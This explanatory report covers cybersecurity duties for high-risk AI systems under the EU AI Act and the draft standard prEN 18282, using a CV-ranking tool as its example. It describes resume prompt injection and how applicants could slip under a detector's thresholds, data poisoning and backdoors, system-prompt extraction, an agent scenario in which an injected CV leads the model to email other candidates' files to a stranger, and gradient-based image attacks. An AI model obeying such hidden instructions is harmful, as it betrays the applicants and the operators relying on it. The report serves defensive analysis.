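# Security tools for high-risk AI systems and why many are still immature

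## High-risk AI systems and what ordinary software security relies on

High-risk AI systems are AI products that the European Union's 2024 AI Act subjects to strict requirements because a failure could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists such uses, including exam scoring, creditworthiness checks, tools police use to evaluate evidence, and safety components in water and electricity supply. AI in medical devices and machinery can also count as high-risk. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against attack, but a 2026 amendment postponed the date this requirement takes effect, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

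Much of the protection a high-risk AI system needs is ordinary software security, because the system runs on servers, networks and databases like any other software. For this reason, *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, treats AI-specific measures as an addition to existing practice. Existing practice protects confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the information), integrity (nobody can corrupt it) and availability (it is there when people need it). The tools for this are decades old, while the tools for AI-specific protection are newer and often less dependable, partly because of how an AI model gets its behaviour.

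### An example: ranking job applications

A company might buy software that uses a large language model to read every applicant's CV, compare it with the job description and give recruiters a ranked list. The model has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance classes this kind of ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters may override it, because its scores are still a primary input to their decision.

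Some job applicants try to cheat automated CV screening. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting platform hireEZ for text that software can extract but a human reader cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. About 1% of the CVs contained hidden text. More than 90% of the hidden passages held no instructions, only extra material such as lists of skills or invented experience. The rest gave the model direct instructions. These figures count all attempts, whether or not they affected a ranking.

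### Model and system

The word "AI" can refer to a model or a system, which the law treats separately. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that joins the parts. In the hiring example, the parameters are part of the model. The program that extracts text from PDFs, the standing instructions that tell the model how to score (its system prompt), the applicant database and the recruiter's screen are parts of the system outside the model. A CV is input, so it belongs to neither. The Act makes a similar distinction. Recital 97, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes models as essential components of AI systems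 that are not systems on their own.

The duties on high-risk AI apply to systems, but researchers mostly build and test defences for models. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that a provider has to assess each component separately and then combine the results. They also suggest checking whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining the model replaced with human-written rules and asking whether the problem would disappear.

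By this test, a hidden sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate exploits an AI-specific weakness, because it would have no effect on a hand-written keyword counter. A hidden list of skills would fool the keyword counter too. On this reading, most of what Zhang and colleagues found is an old trick that also works on new software, and comparing the visible page with the extracted text would help against it whether or not the product contains a model.

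### Learned behaviour

A hand-written screening tool for driving jobs might include a line of code that rejects applicants without a licence. Anyone with access to the code can find, read and change that line. A trained model has no such line, because its developer collects examples and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters in small steps until the outputs fit the examples better. A large language model has billions of parameters. Any weight a model gives to a licence is spread across many of its parameters, mixed in with everything else it has learned. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives this opacity as a reason for regulation, since it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision, and therefore whether it treated a job applicant unfairly.

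Inspecting the model's internals would solve only part of the problem, because there is no complete description of what the model should do. Nobody has written down the correct rank for every possible CV, and good recruiters would disagree about many of them. Developers therefore test the model on examples they kept out of training and report how often it gets them right. That figure is an average over cases similar to the test set, so it does not cover the different cases an attacker can look for.

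### What conventional security takes for granted

Conventional cybersecurity (security practice not specific to AI) starts from a specification. For example, if a payroll website should show a salary only to the employee and the employee's manager, a tester can check this by logging in as someone else. If the salary is visible, the site clearly has a fault.

Ordinary software security also relies on a boundary between instructions and data. Databases, web browsers and processors carry out instructions but only store or display data, and many of the worst software flaws let an attacker get instructions carried out by submitting them as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the good remedies enforce the boundary itself. Some ARM processors, for example, tag regions of memory by purpose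 and enforce the separation in hardware. Language models receive instructions and data as one run of text, with no such boundary to enforce, so the fix for databases does not work for them.

A conventional software vulnerability is usually in particular lines of code. An engineer can change those lines, repeat the attack to confirm that it now fails, and send the same patch to every customer. An AI model has no equivalent lines to edit. Developers can retrain it on better examples, but this changes many parameters at once, so they have to test again for both the old flaw and new ones.

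Because flaws in ordinary software can be traced to specific places in the code, the industry can keep track of them. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, or CVE, gives each publicly reported flaw a number. It defines a vulnerability, in the wording that Nolte and colleagues quote, as an exploitable weakness with a "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". A companion scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. CVE-2025-1094, for example, is a flaw in the PostgreSQL database. According to Invicti's *SQL injection prevention cheat sheet*, attackers used it against BeyondTrust's remote-support software and reached organisations including the US Treasury Department. An administrator can look up the number, see which versions contain the flaw and install a corrected one.

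### The attacks that the AI Act names

The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists five things that technical measures must address where appropriate. Four are attacks with a settled research literature, but the fifth, "model flaws", is much harder to define.

Data poisoning is tampering with the data from which a model learns. Suppose the hiring company retrains its model each year on past applications and the recruiters' decisions. If someone with access to that archive adds two hundred invented applicants who all list the same obscure certificate and were all hired, next year's model may favour the certificate. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour, which appears only when a chosen trigger is present, a backdoor. The draft European standard on the subject, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), extends the term to cover tampering with documents that a system looks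 up while running.

Model poisoning is tampering one step further up the supply chain. Most companies start from a language model that someone else has trained, so an attacker who uploads an altered copy of a popular free model to a download site can affect every product built on that copy.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Model evasion is the wider term for causing errors on chosen inputs. For example, a change to the pixels of a medical scan, too faint for a doctor to notice, might change a model's diagnosis from diseased to healthy. An instruction hidden in a CV also fits the Act's wording because it is an input designed to cause a mistake, even though it is not a slight alteration. CEN-CENELEC define this separately as indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in material the system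 will later process instead of typing them in directly.

Confidentiality attacks extract information that should stay private, usually by sending the system many queries and studying its outputs. An outsider might submit a named person's CV to the ranking tool and infer from an unusually confident score that the person's earlier application was in the training data. Other confidentiality attacks reconstruct the training data, copy the model's behaviour closely enough to build a competing system, or extract the system prompt containing the company's scoring criteria.

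Nolte and colleagues observe that "model flaws" has no counterpart in the machine-learning literature. In software, a flaw is normally a bug, an error somebody made while coding, but the four attacks listed before the term mostly exploit normal properties of a model that works as built. Nolte and colleagues propose reading the term as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. A clear example would be a ranking model that has learned, without anyone intending it, to score longer CVs higher, which applicants who find out exploit by padding theirs. This reading is sensible, but it gives a provider little idea of when the search for flaws is finished.

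### Attackers who adapt

These definitions don't cover what the attacker knows about the defence, though test results depend heavily on it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and adjusts to it. Conventional security engineers assume that attackers know a system's design, and they keep only the key secret.

One of the two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built may depend on applicants not knowing how it works. It first runs four mechanical checks, which flag type smaller than about four points, text whose colour lies within a set distance of the background, regions with almost no variation in brightness, and regions where ink covers less than 1.5% of the area. A language model then judges whatever the checks have flagged, and a CV that trips none of them counts as clean. The study assumes that applicants cannot see how the screening works, which is reasonable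 for counting what past applicants did. But an applicant who had read the thresholds could try type sizes and colours just on the permitted side of each. The second detector compares an image of the page with the extracted text and has no such thresholds, so this trick alone would not get past it.

Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, tests defences on a benchmark of synthetic CVs. Some of the attack text uses known phrasings, and some imitates an attacker who rewords the instruction to get around the filter. An attack counts only if it changes the screening outcome. With every filter in place, 16.7% of attacks still succeeded. Fencing off the candidate's text and telling the model to treat it as inert reduced measured success to zero. But the simulated attacker adapts to the filter, not the fence, so the result is weak evidence of how the fence would fare against someone trying to defeat it.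 David C expects such marking to make attacks harder but not to rule them out, and warns against filtering for known bad phrases because attacks can be reworded endlessly.

### Four questions for a security tool

Defences against such different attacks need a common yardstick. The maturity test applied to each of them here is a set of four questions, which no law or standard prescribes:

1. Can anyone measure its effect? For AI defences the usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal.
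2. Does it survive adaptive attack?
3. What does it cost, in money, speed, accuracy or developers' time?
4. Can engineers repair its failures, and know that the repair has worked?

Parameterised database queries are an example of a mature security tool. They protect against SQL injection, an attack on programs that talk to databases in the query language SQL. A vulnerable program builds its query by pasting whatever the user typed into a command such as "find the account where the name is '…'". An attacker who types `tom' or '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's account. In a parameterised query, the programmer writes the full command first, with a question mark where the name will go, and passes the name separately. The database then looks for a customer whose name is that entire string. The *SQL Injection Prevention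 Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, says the database will always distinguish code from data, whatever the user supplies.

Parameterised queries are easy to check, because a reviewer can search the code for any query that does not take its values as parameters. Adaptive attackers gain nothing from knowing the method, because the command's structure is fixed before their text arrives. OWASP strongly discourages an older technique, escaping, in which the program tries to neutralise dangerous characters in the input, and does not guarantee that it stops every injection. Switching to parameters means changing a few lines per query in practically any programming language. Table names, column names and sort order cannot be parameters, so the programmer has to check the user's choice of these against a list of permitted values. When someone finds a vulnerable query, the programmer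 can rewrite it so that the same attack fails.

Developers were slow to adopt effective defences against SQL injection. David C writes that the attack dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches had pushed developers towards safer defaults. Invicti, which sells tools for finding such flaws, stresses that it has not gone away. The two sources differ over how much unprotected code remains, but neither doubts that the defences work.

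Parameterised queries are also a narrow remedy, because they prevent only injection. When a customer changes the account number in a web request to a neighbour's, nothing is injected, so the query will fetch the neighbour's balance if the program has permission to read it. OWASP therefore recommends giving each database account only the access it needs, however the queries are written.

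## Europe's cybersecurity requirement and the draft standard written to meet it

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attack, but it doesn't specify a tool, test or pass mark for determining whether they do. A company that sells CV-ranking software, for example, must decide for itself which defences are enough, and may later have to justify that decision to an authority. A European standard that would make the decision easier is still a draft.

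### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15, paragraph 5, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Solutions for weaknesses specific to AI must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the listed attacks, from data poisoning to model flaws.

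Paragraph 5 of Article 15 covers only deliberate attacks, while accidents come under paragraph 4, on robustness. For example, a new CV template that scrambles the text extraction is a robustness problem, but an instruction hidden in the CV by an applicant is a cybersecurity problem. Nolte and colleagues find this split awkward because the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act also counts accidental causes as cybersecurity, and a certificate under that law can establish compliance with Article 15.

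The two paragraphs also differ in strictness. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, while paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues think this may be because providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name) have more control over their own errors than over outsiders. Paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures, such as rules about which staff may edit the archive of past applications, whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. Employers who use a ranking tool have a separate duty to take organisational measures, which narrows this gap.

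The requirement depends heavily on the word "appropriate", which Nolte and colleagues interpret using other articles of the Act. They take the relevant risks to be those to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the relevant circumstances to be any known or foreseeable ones that could affect cybersecurity. A provider must consider the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and may leave some risk in place if it is acceptable. No provider can guarantee complete protection, because it cannot anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to defences.

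This gives the company a procedure but no numerical threshold. Article 15 does not settle whether a system is secure enough if one hidden instruction in fifty still lifts a candidate onto the interview list. Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but it names only accuracy and robustness, so cybersecurity falls under "any other relevant performance metrics". Systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither word. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a consistent system might be one whose scores vary little over time, though how much variation is acceptable depends on the context.

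### The Joint Research Centre's warning

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, took up the problem before the law was final. The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) analysed the Commission's original proposal and set out four principles:

1. The requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its components, such as the model.
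2. The provider has to carry out a security risk assessment that takes account of the system's design.
3. Security takes continuous work that combines proven cybersecurity practice with AI-specific controls.
4. The state of the art for securing AI models has limits.

The JRC judged that many AI-specific tools were not mature enough to secure certain models individually. A high-risk system can still use such a model and comply if measures elsewhere in the system deal effectively with the risks. But the JRC warned that this will not always work, and that some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply.

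The JRC takes "state of the art" to mean generally accepted practice, not the newest research. Providers therefore don't have to adopt newly published defences, but the accepted ones may not protect much. If accepted practice against prompt injection consists of filters that an applicant can get round by rewording, a company can follow it and still sell a tool that applicants can manipulate. The warning about systems that cannot comply makes sense only if the defences also have to work, because otherwise every provider could comply by installing the customary ones.

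### How the draft standard is built

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, to write standards for the Act. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that anyone who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. A company that doesn't follow it has to show for itself that it meets those requirements.

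The draft for Article 15(5) is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). "prEN" marks a European standard still in preparation, so any of the wording may change before publication. The draft covers only AI-specific security. The underlying servers and networks still need conventional security, which other standards cover. According to the *prEN 18282* project page of DIN, the German standards body, the draft is mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market, in any sector. The contents, introduction, scope and many of the definitions are free to read, and DIN (2026) sells the full draft from €149.80.

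The main clauses follow a sequence. A provider determines the relevant circumstances, identifies the system's AI-specific vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them, and works out which risks matter. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each end with a part that links them to the other steps, so a provider should be able to explain which vulnerability a given filter addresses.

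The clause on measures covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. For each, it has a separate part for each of the Act's five verbs, which are prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. "Control" is narrower here than in "security control". CEN-CENELEC define it as a measure to "limit, contain, or manage the consequences" of threats or attacks over time. An example would be an access rule that keeps a successful attacker away from other applicants' files.

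Threats related to generative AI, including large language models, get a single clause with no such subdivisions. That clause begins on page 35, and the clause on testing begins on page 36. The CV-ranking tool is built on a large language model, so its provider would probably need this short clause more than most of the grid.

The draft's results feed into the overall risk management that the Act already requires, and the draft does not set up a separate system. Another draft standard, prEN 18228, covers that overall risk management but is further behind. DIN (2026) opened the German public consultation on prEN 18228 on 11 September 2026 and scheduled it to run for two months.

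### The job-application system, step by step

The clause titles are enough to show how the CV-ranking company would work through the draft, but the details below are illustrations, not CEN-CENELEC requirements.

The company first describes the tool's circumstances. The tool accepts files from anyone, runs on a language model bought from another firm, and retrains each year on past applications and recruiters' decisions. Recruiters can override the ranking but seldom have time to read every CV. The company then lists what an attacker might want to change or steal, including the training archive, the model's parameters, the system prompt and the applicant database. The draft's binding annex of AI-specific assets should help with this list.

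CEN-CENELEC use an unusually narrow definition of "circumstances", limiting it to short-term, situational conditions. They call long-term, structural conditions the "environment". Nolte and colleagues read "circumstances" in the Act as covering anything foreseeable that affects security. A provider that took CEN-CENELEC's definition literally might record this month's surge in applications but omit the fact that strangers can always upload files. CEN-CENELEC probably don't intend that omission, because the clause also has a part on operational context.

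Vulnerabilities and threats come next. One vulnerability is that the language model receives the scoring instructions and the CV as a single run of text, and the matching threat is an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The training archive is vulnerable if anyone can add a record without a check, and the threat might be a former employee whose password still works.

The draft defines risk as a combination of the size of the possible loss and the probability of the incident. The company can start its probability estimate for hidden instructions from the counts by Zhang and colleagues, which work out at fewer than about 100 CVs in 100,000. Few companies will have a comparable count for planted training records, but the draft lets them use probabilities estimated subjectively or expressed only in words. Two companies with the same tool could therefore reach different conclusions about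 which risks deserve attention.

The company then chooses measures for each risk. For two of the attacks, they might look like this:

| Function | Planted records in the training archive | Hidden instructions in a CV |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept only records that match a real application | Compare the visible page with the extracted text |
| Detect | Look for rare qualifications that almost always go with "hired" | Flag CVs whose rank falls sharply without the hidden text |
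| Respond | Halt the retraining and keep last year's model | Set the CV aside for a recruiter to read |
| Resolve | Delete the records, retrain and test for the trigger | Correct the text extraction and repeat the attack |
| Control | Have recruiters review a random sample of low-ranked candidates | Give the model no power to reject anyone by itself |

Most of these measures apply outside the model. Retraining is the hardest, because the company has to find every planted record and then show that the new model no longer reacts to a trigger the company may not have identified.

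The draft standard then covers testing, with separate parts for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-teaming (attacking the system with permission). One part covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, which matter a good deal if the CV tool relies on a hidden-text detector with fixed thresholds. Another covers events in the system's life that call for new tests, and the yearly retraining would be an obvious candidate.

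The last part on testing covers acceptance criteria, where the missing number matters again. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to move a candidate up the ranking and all fail. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The 1% applies only to attacks like the ones the testers chose, and an applicant could invent others. CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The standard's usefulness to the CV company will depend largely on whether those criteria specify how hard testers must try and how many successful attacks are too many.

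### When a defence is not attainable

The draft's introduction contains four principles for interpreting it. Principle 3 states that techniques and tools "cannot be equally mature or available for all AI system types and contexts". When a specific technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. Principle 4 states that the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

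The CV company might rely on Principle 3 for its language model. It cannot search the model's training data for poisoned examples because the supplier holds the data. Instead, it could test the model's behaviour on thousands of CVs, use the ranking only as advice and have recruiters check a sample of the results. It would then record why it could not inspect the data and why it considers these measures an adequate substitute.

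This flexibility is reasonable because without it, a standard would have to demand defences that nobody can build or leave out every attack for which no good defence exists. But it also relies heavily on the provider's written justification, which few outsiders may read. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, accredited outside assessors currently deal with only one of the uses in Annex III, biometric systems. The provider of a hiring tool therefore does its own assessment, and an authority may look at the justification only after something has gone wrong. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies simplify their technical documentation.

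Another part of the amendment may reduce how often providers have to justify skipping a check. A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. With such an agreement, the CV company may find that it can do some checks it thought impossible, although they would be expensive.

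Principle 3 is more lenient than the JRC's report. The JRC considered the possibility that some systems cannot comply, and systems must comply before they can be sold. Principle 3 lets a provider in that position use alternatives if it justifies them. This is consistent with the JRC's position if "justified" means that the alternative reduces the risk to an acceptable level, but not if the provider only has to explain why nothing better was available. The second reading would be hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires resilience and makes no exception for providers without good tools.

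### Late standards and a later start

The Commission wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. DIN gives 2 October 2024 as the start of the prEN 18282 project, which left seven months for work that usually takes years. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists 27 August 2025 as the due date for submitting the draft to public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies vote and comment. The draft was submitted on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the rules for most high-risk systems were at that time due to apply, on 2 August 2026.

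The Commission had already proposed, on 19 November 2025, tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, which represents Europe's trade unions. The final law set fixed dates instead. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council agreed on 29 June, and the law was signed on 8 July. The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* from ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology. It entered into force six days before the old deadline.

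Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay partly to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duty will begin even if the standard is late again, and providers can't be sure they will have a finished standard by then.

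Many existing systems will have longer to comply, because the rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. The CV company could launch its tool in November 2027 and keep selling an unchanged version without meeting Article 15. The recital on the exemption covers design changes but does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether the yearly update would end the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

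Under the amendment, the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Until that law has its own AI standards, machine makers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards, so prEN 18282 could apply to factory robots too. For other products, the Commission must request standards that let a manufacturer meet the AI Act and its sector's law together. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where sector law already protects people equally well and providers can skip some of the Act's requirements. Article 15 is among the articles this could affect.

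DIN took comments on the draft in Germany until 15 July 2026. In the enquiry on a sister draft, the quality-management standard, countries had twelve weeks to vote and comment, according to adamleonsmith's October 2025 post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Lithuanian project page for the CEN-CENELEC draft lists a formal vote as a later stage. The catalogue still shows prEN 18282 at the enquiry stage and not harmonised, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. If CEN-CENELEC keep to that date and the Commission then cites the standard promptly, providers of hiring tools will have a little under eleven months to apply it.

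### Overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", a category that includes much ordinary software. A high-risk AI system also covered by this law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The 2026 amendment copies this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it easier to find, not to change its effect.

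The rule saves companies a second set of paperwork, but it has a limit. According to a recital to the amendment, compliance carries over only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15. Suppose the CV company declares that its product encrypts data, receives prompt updates and has no default passwords. These measures are useful, but they do not protect the model against an instruction in white type to recommend the candidate. For the declaration to count in full, it would also have to cover such AI-specific attacks, which the rule makes no easier to prevent.

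The Act treats cybersecurity as a matter of product safety. In slides for an ENISA webinar, the Commission's AI Office (2025) stated that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is "by definition" not safe under the Act. On that view, a company whose CV-ranking tool is easily manipulated cannot defend it by showing that it ranks honest CVs accurately.

### Objections to the requirement and the draft

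Nolte and colleagues mainly object to undefined terms. They asked for standards to explain "model flaws" and to require a process for finding vulnerabilities. The draft covers such a process and defines a model flaw as a "weakness or deficiency in the design, architecture, configuration, or implementation" of a model that someone exploits. According to the notes to the definition, flaws can arise from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour". That describes almost every language model that a user can prompt into breaking its developer's rules, so the category is clearly wide, but the definition gives providers little help in deciding what falls outside it.

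Other commentators distrust the reliance on standards itself. Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, raised this problem for the Act's cybersecurity rules a few months before the law was adopted. The presumption of conformity makes the problem serious, because every company that follows a weak harmonised standard gets the legal benefit while its product remains open to attack. Nolte and colleagues add that standards can fall behind the technology, and they warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the measure that makes its system look best. A provider of a CV tool could do something similar by testing only against attacks that its filter already catches.

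CEN-CENELEC seem to have tried to keep the draft from ageing quickly. Its binding clauses set out a process, while a non-binding annex gives examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures and covers how threats evolve. A process can still apply after a new attack is discovered, when a fixed list of approved defences might be out of date. However, a company can complete every step and still choose defences that fail, so it is still reasonable to worry about unreliable standards, at least until the acceptance criteria are final.

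The list of attacks also fits AI agents poorly. In these systems, a model takes actions through other software. Suppose the hiring company lets its model search the applicant database and send emails. A hidden instruction in one CV could make the model email other candidates' files to a stranger. The Act describes evasion as using an input designed to make the model "make a mistake", which fits a misread image better than a sequence of wrongful actions. The harm also depends on what the model has permission to do, and none of the five attack names refers to permissions.

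This weakness affects the draft's grid more than the legal duty. The opening sentence of Article 15(5) covers any attempt to alter a system's use or outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and Nolte and colleagues read the list of attacks that follows as open-ended. CEN-CENELEC's definition of indirect prompt injection is also broad enough to include the theft of the files, since it covers any effort to influence a system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". A provider of an agent therefore has a duty and a definition, but the draft's single undivided clause on generative AI offers less structure than a provider concerned about altered images would get.

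The JRC's first principle partly answers all these objections. Because the requirement applies to the system as a whole, a provider does not need a model that resists every hidden instruction. The hiring company can remove the model's access to other candidates' files and its ability to email strangers, so that the attack fails even if the model obeys the hidden instruction. Engineers can check these restrictions with the ordinary methods of software security, and the restrictions work regardless of how the attacker words the instruction.

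The answer is weaker when the system's output is the model's own judgement. If a hidden sentence in a CV raises a candidate from fortieth place to third, no permission setting will reveal it, because the model is allowed to rank candidates. The company can still compare the visible page with the extracted text, or ask a recruiter to read the CV. A hospital whose model reads scans may have no such independent check, because a doctor may be unable to see altered pixels and a second model may make the same mistake. The hospital can protect the scan on its way from the scanner to the model, which is conventional security and well worth doing. But if an attacker gets past that protection, the hospital depends on the model's own resistance.

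## Defences against altered images

Researchers have studied AI-specific attacks longest in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "healthy" and "diseased". A hospital that relies on its model's own resistance to altered scans can therefore draw on more than a decade of research. The best defences measurably help, but only against changes of a particular kind and size, and a real attacker may use other kinds.

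### How a small change flips the answer

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The model uses these numbers to calculate a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score.

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how much a slight increase in each number in the image would raise or lower the probability of the correct answer. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. Developers use the same kind of calculation in training to adjust the model's parameters, but the attacker uses it to adjust the image and increase the error.

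Each change can be faint because there are so many of them. Suppose shifting one value by 8 levels moves a score by a thousandth of a point. Shifting all 3,072 values in the harmful directions would then move it by about three points, which may be enough to give another category the highest score. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out.

The attacker's problem is to make the model's error as large as possible without exceeding a size limit:

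max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and δ the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The most common limit, written ℓ∞, caps the change to each pixel value separately, often at 8/255 (8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness). Another limit, ℓ2, caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

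The standard way to search for an effective δ is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from a random permitted change, moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, trims whatever exceeds the limit, and repeats.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses this attack to improve the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the developer's goal as a contest between two sides:

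min over θ of the average, over training images, of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem. The developer looks for parameters that keep the error low even after the attacker has done their worst. For a model that reads scans, one round of training would go as follows:

1. Take a batch of scans with known diagnoses.
2. Attack each scan, using the model's current parameters.
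3. Adjust the parameters so that the model gives the attacked scans their correct diagnoses.
4. Repeat with new scans and new attacks, because the old attacks were designed for a model that has since changed.

Gradient search is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted change, so a low error does not prove that no permitted change could fool the model on the tested images. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested how much the search's results varied. For several images, they started it from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that a model that resists this attack will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories such as horses and trucks, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

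Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each training step by nine. Repairs also take a lot of computation, because they require more of the same training and then new tests.

### Defences that hid the gradient

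Some defences make the attacker's search fail without making the model more robust. For example, a program might round every pixel value to a coarse step before the model receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the model's output, so the slope of that output is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack relies on this slope, so it can't find the images that still fool the model.

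In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued, without offering a proof, that their defences held up against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, while keeping their image alterations within the size limits the designers had set.

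They used a different method for each way of hiding the gradient:

- Some defences included a step with no usable slope, such as a filter that cleans the image. The attackers ran the filter as normal but calculated the gradient as if it returned the image unchanged. This works because a good filter returns nearly the same image.
- Others changed the image or the model at random each time. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.
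- Others passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The attackers rewrote the problem in terms of a different variable, which avoided the chain.

Four of the seven defences that hid gradients had 0% accuracy under attack when used alone. Two others had 5% and 9%, and the seventh had 55%. The two defences that did not hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the other kept 15% against attacks limited to smaller changes to the images.

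Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is that random guessing finds successful attacks where the gradient search finds none. Another is that an attacker who may change the image without limit still sometimes fails, which should be impossible. Other researchers then treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide gradients without showing the signs. Developers of defences for language models later made the same mistake of testing against attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

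The problem persists in recent work on detectors, which try to flag altered images instead of classifying them correctly. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector for self-driving systems that was tested only against attackers who did not know it was there, as its conclusion acknowledges. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes one for medical images and counts "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among its strengths. This is weak evidence that the detector is secure, because the designers of the 2018 defences also believed that theirs resisted informed attackers, and outsiders found the attacks that worked.

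Outside testing takes skilled people a lot of time, though AI agents may reduce the time needed. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published image defences without help. An agent that did well on it would be as useful to an attacker as to a hospital checking a product before buying it.

### The best scores so far

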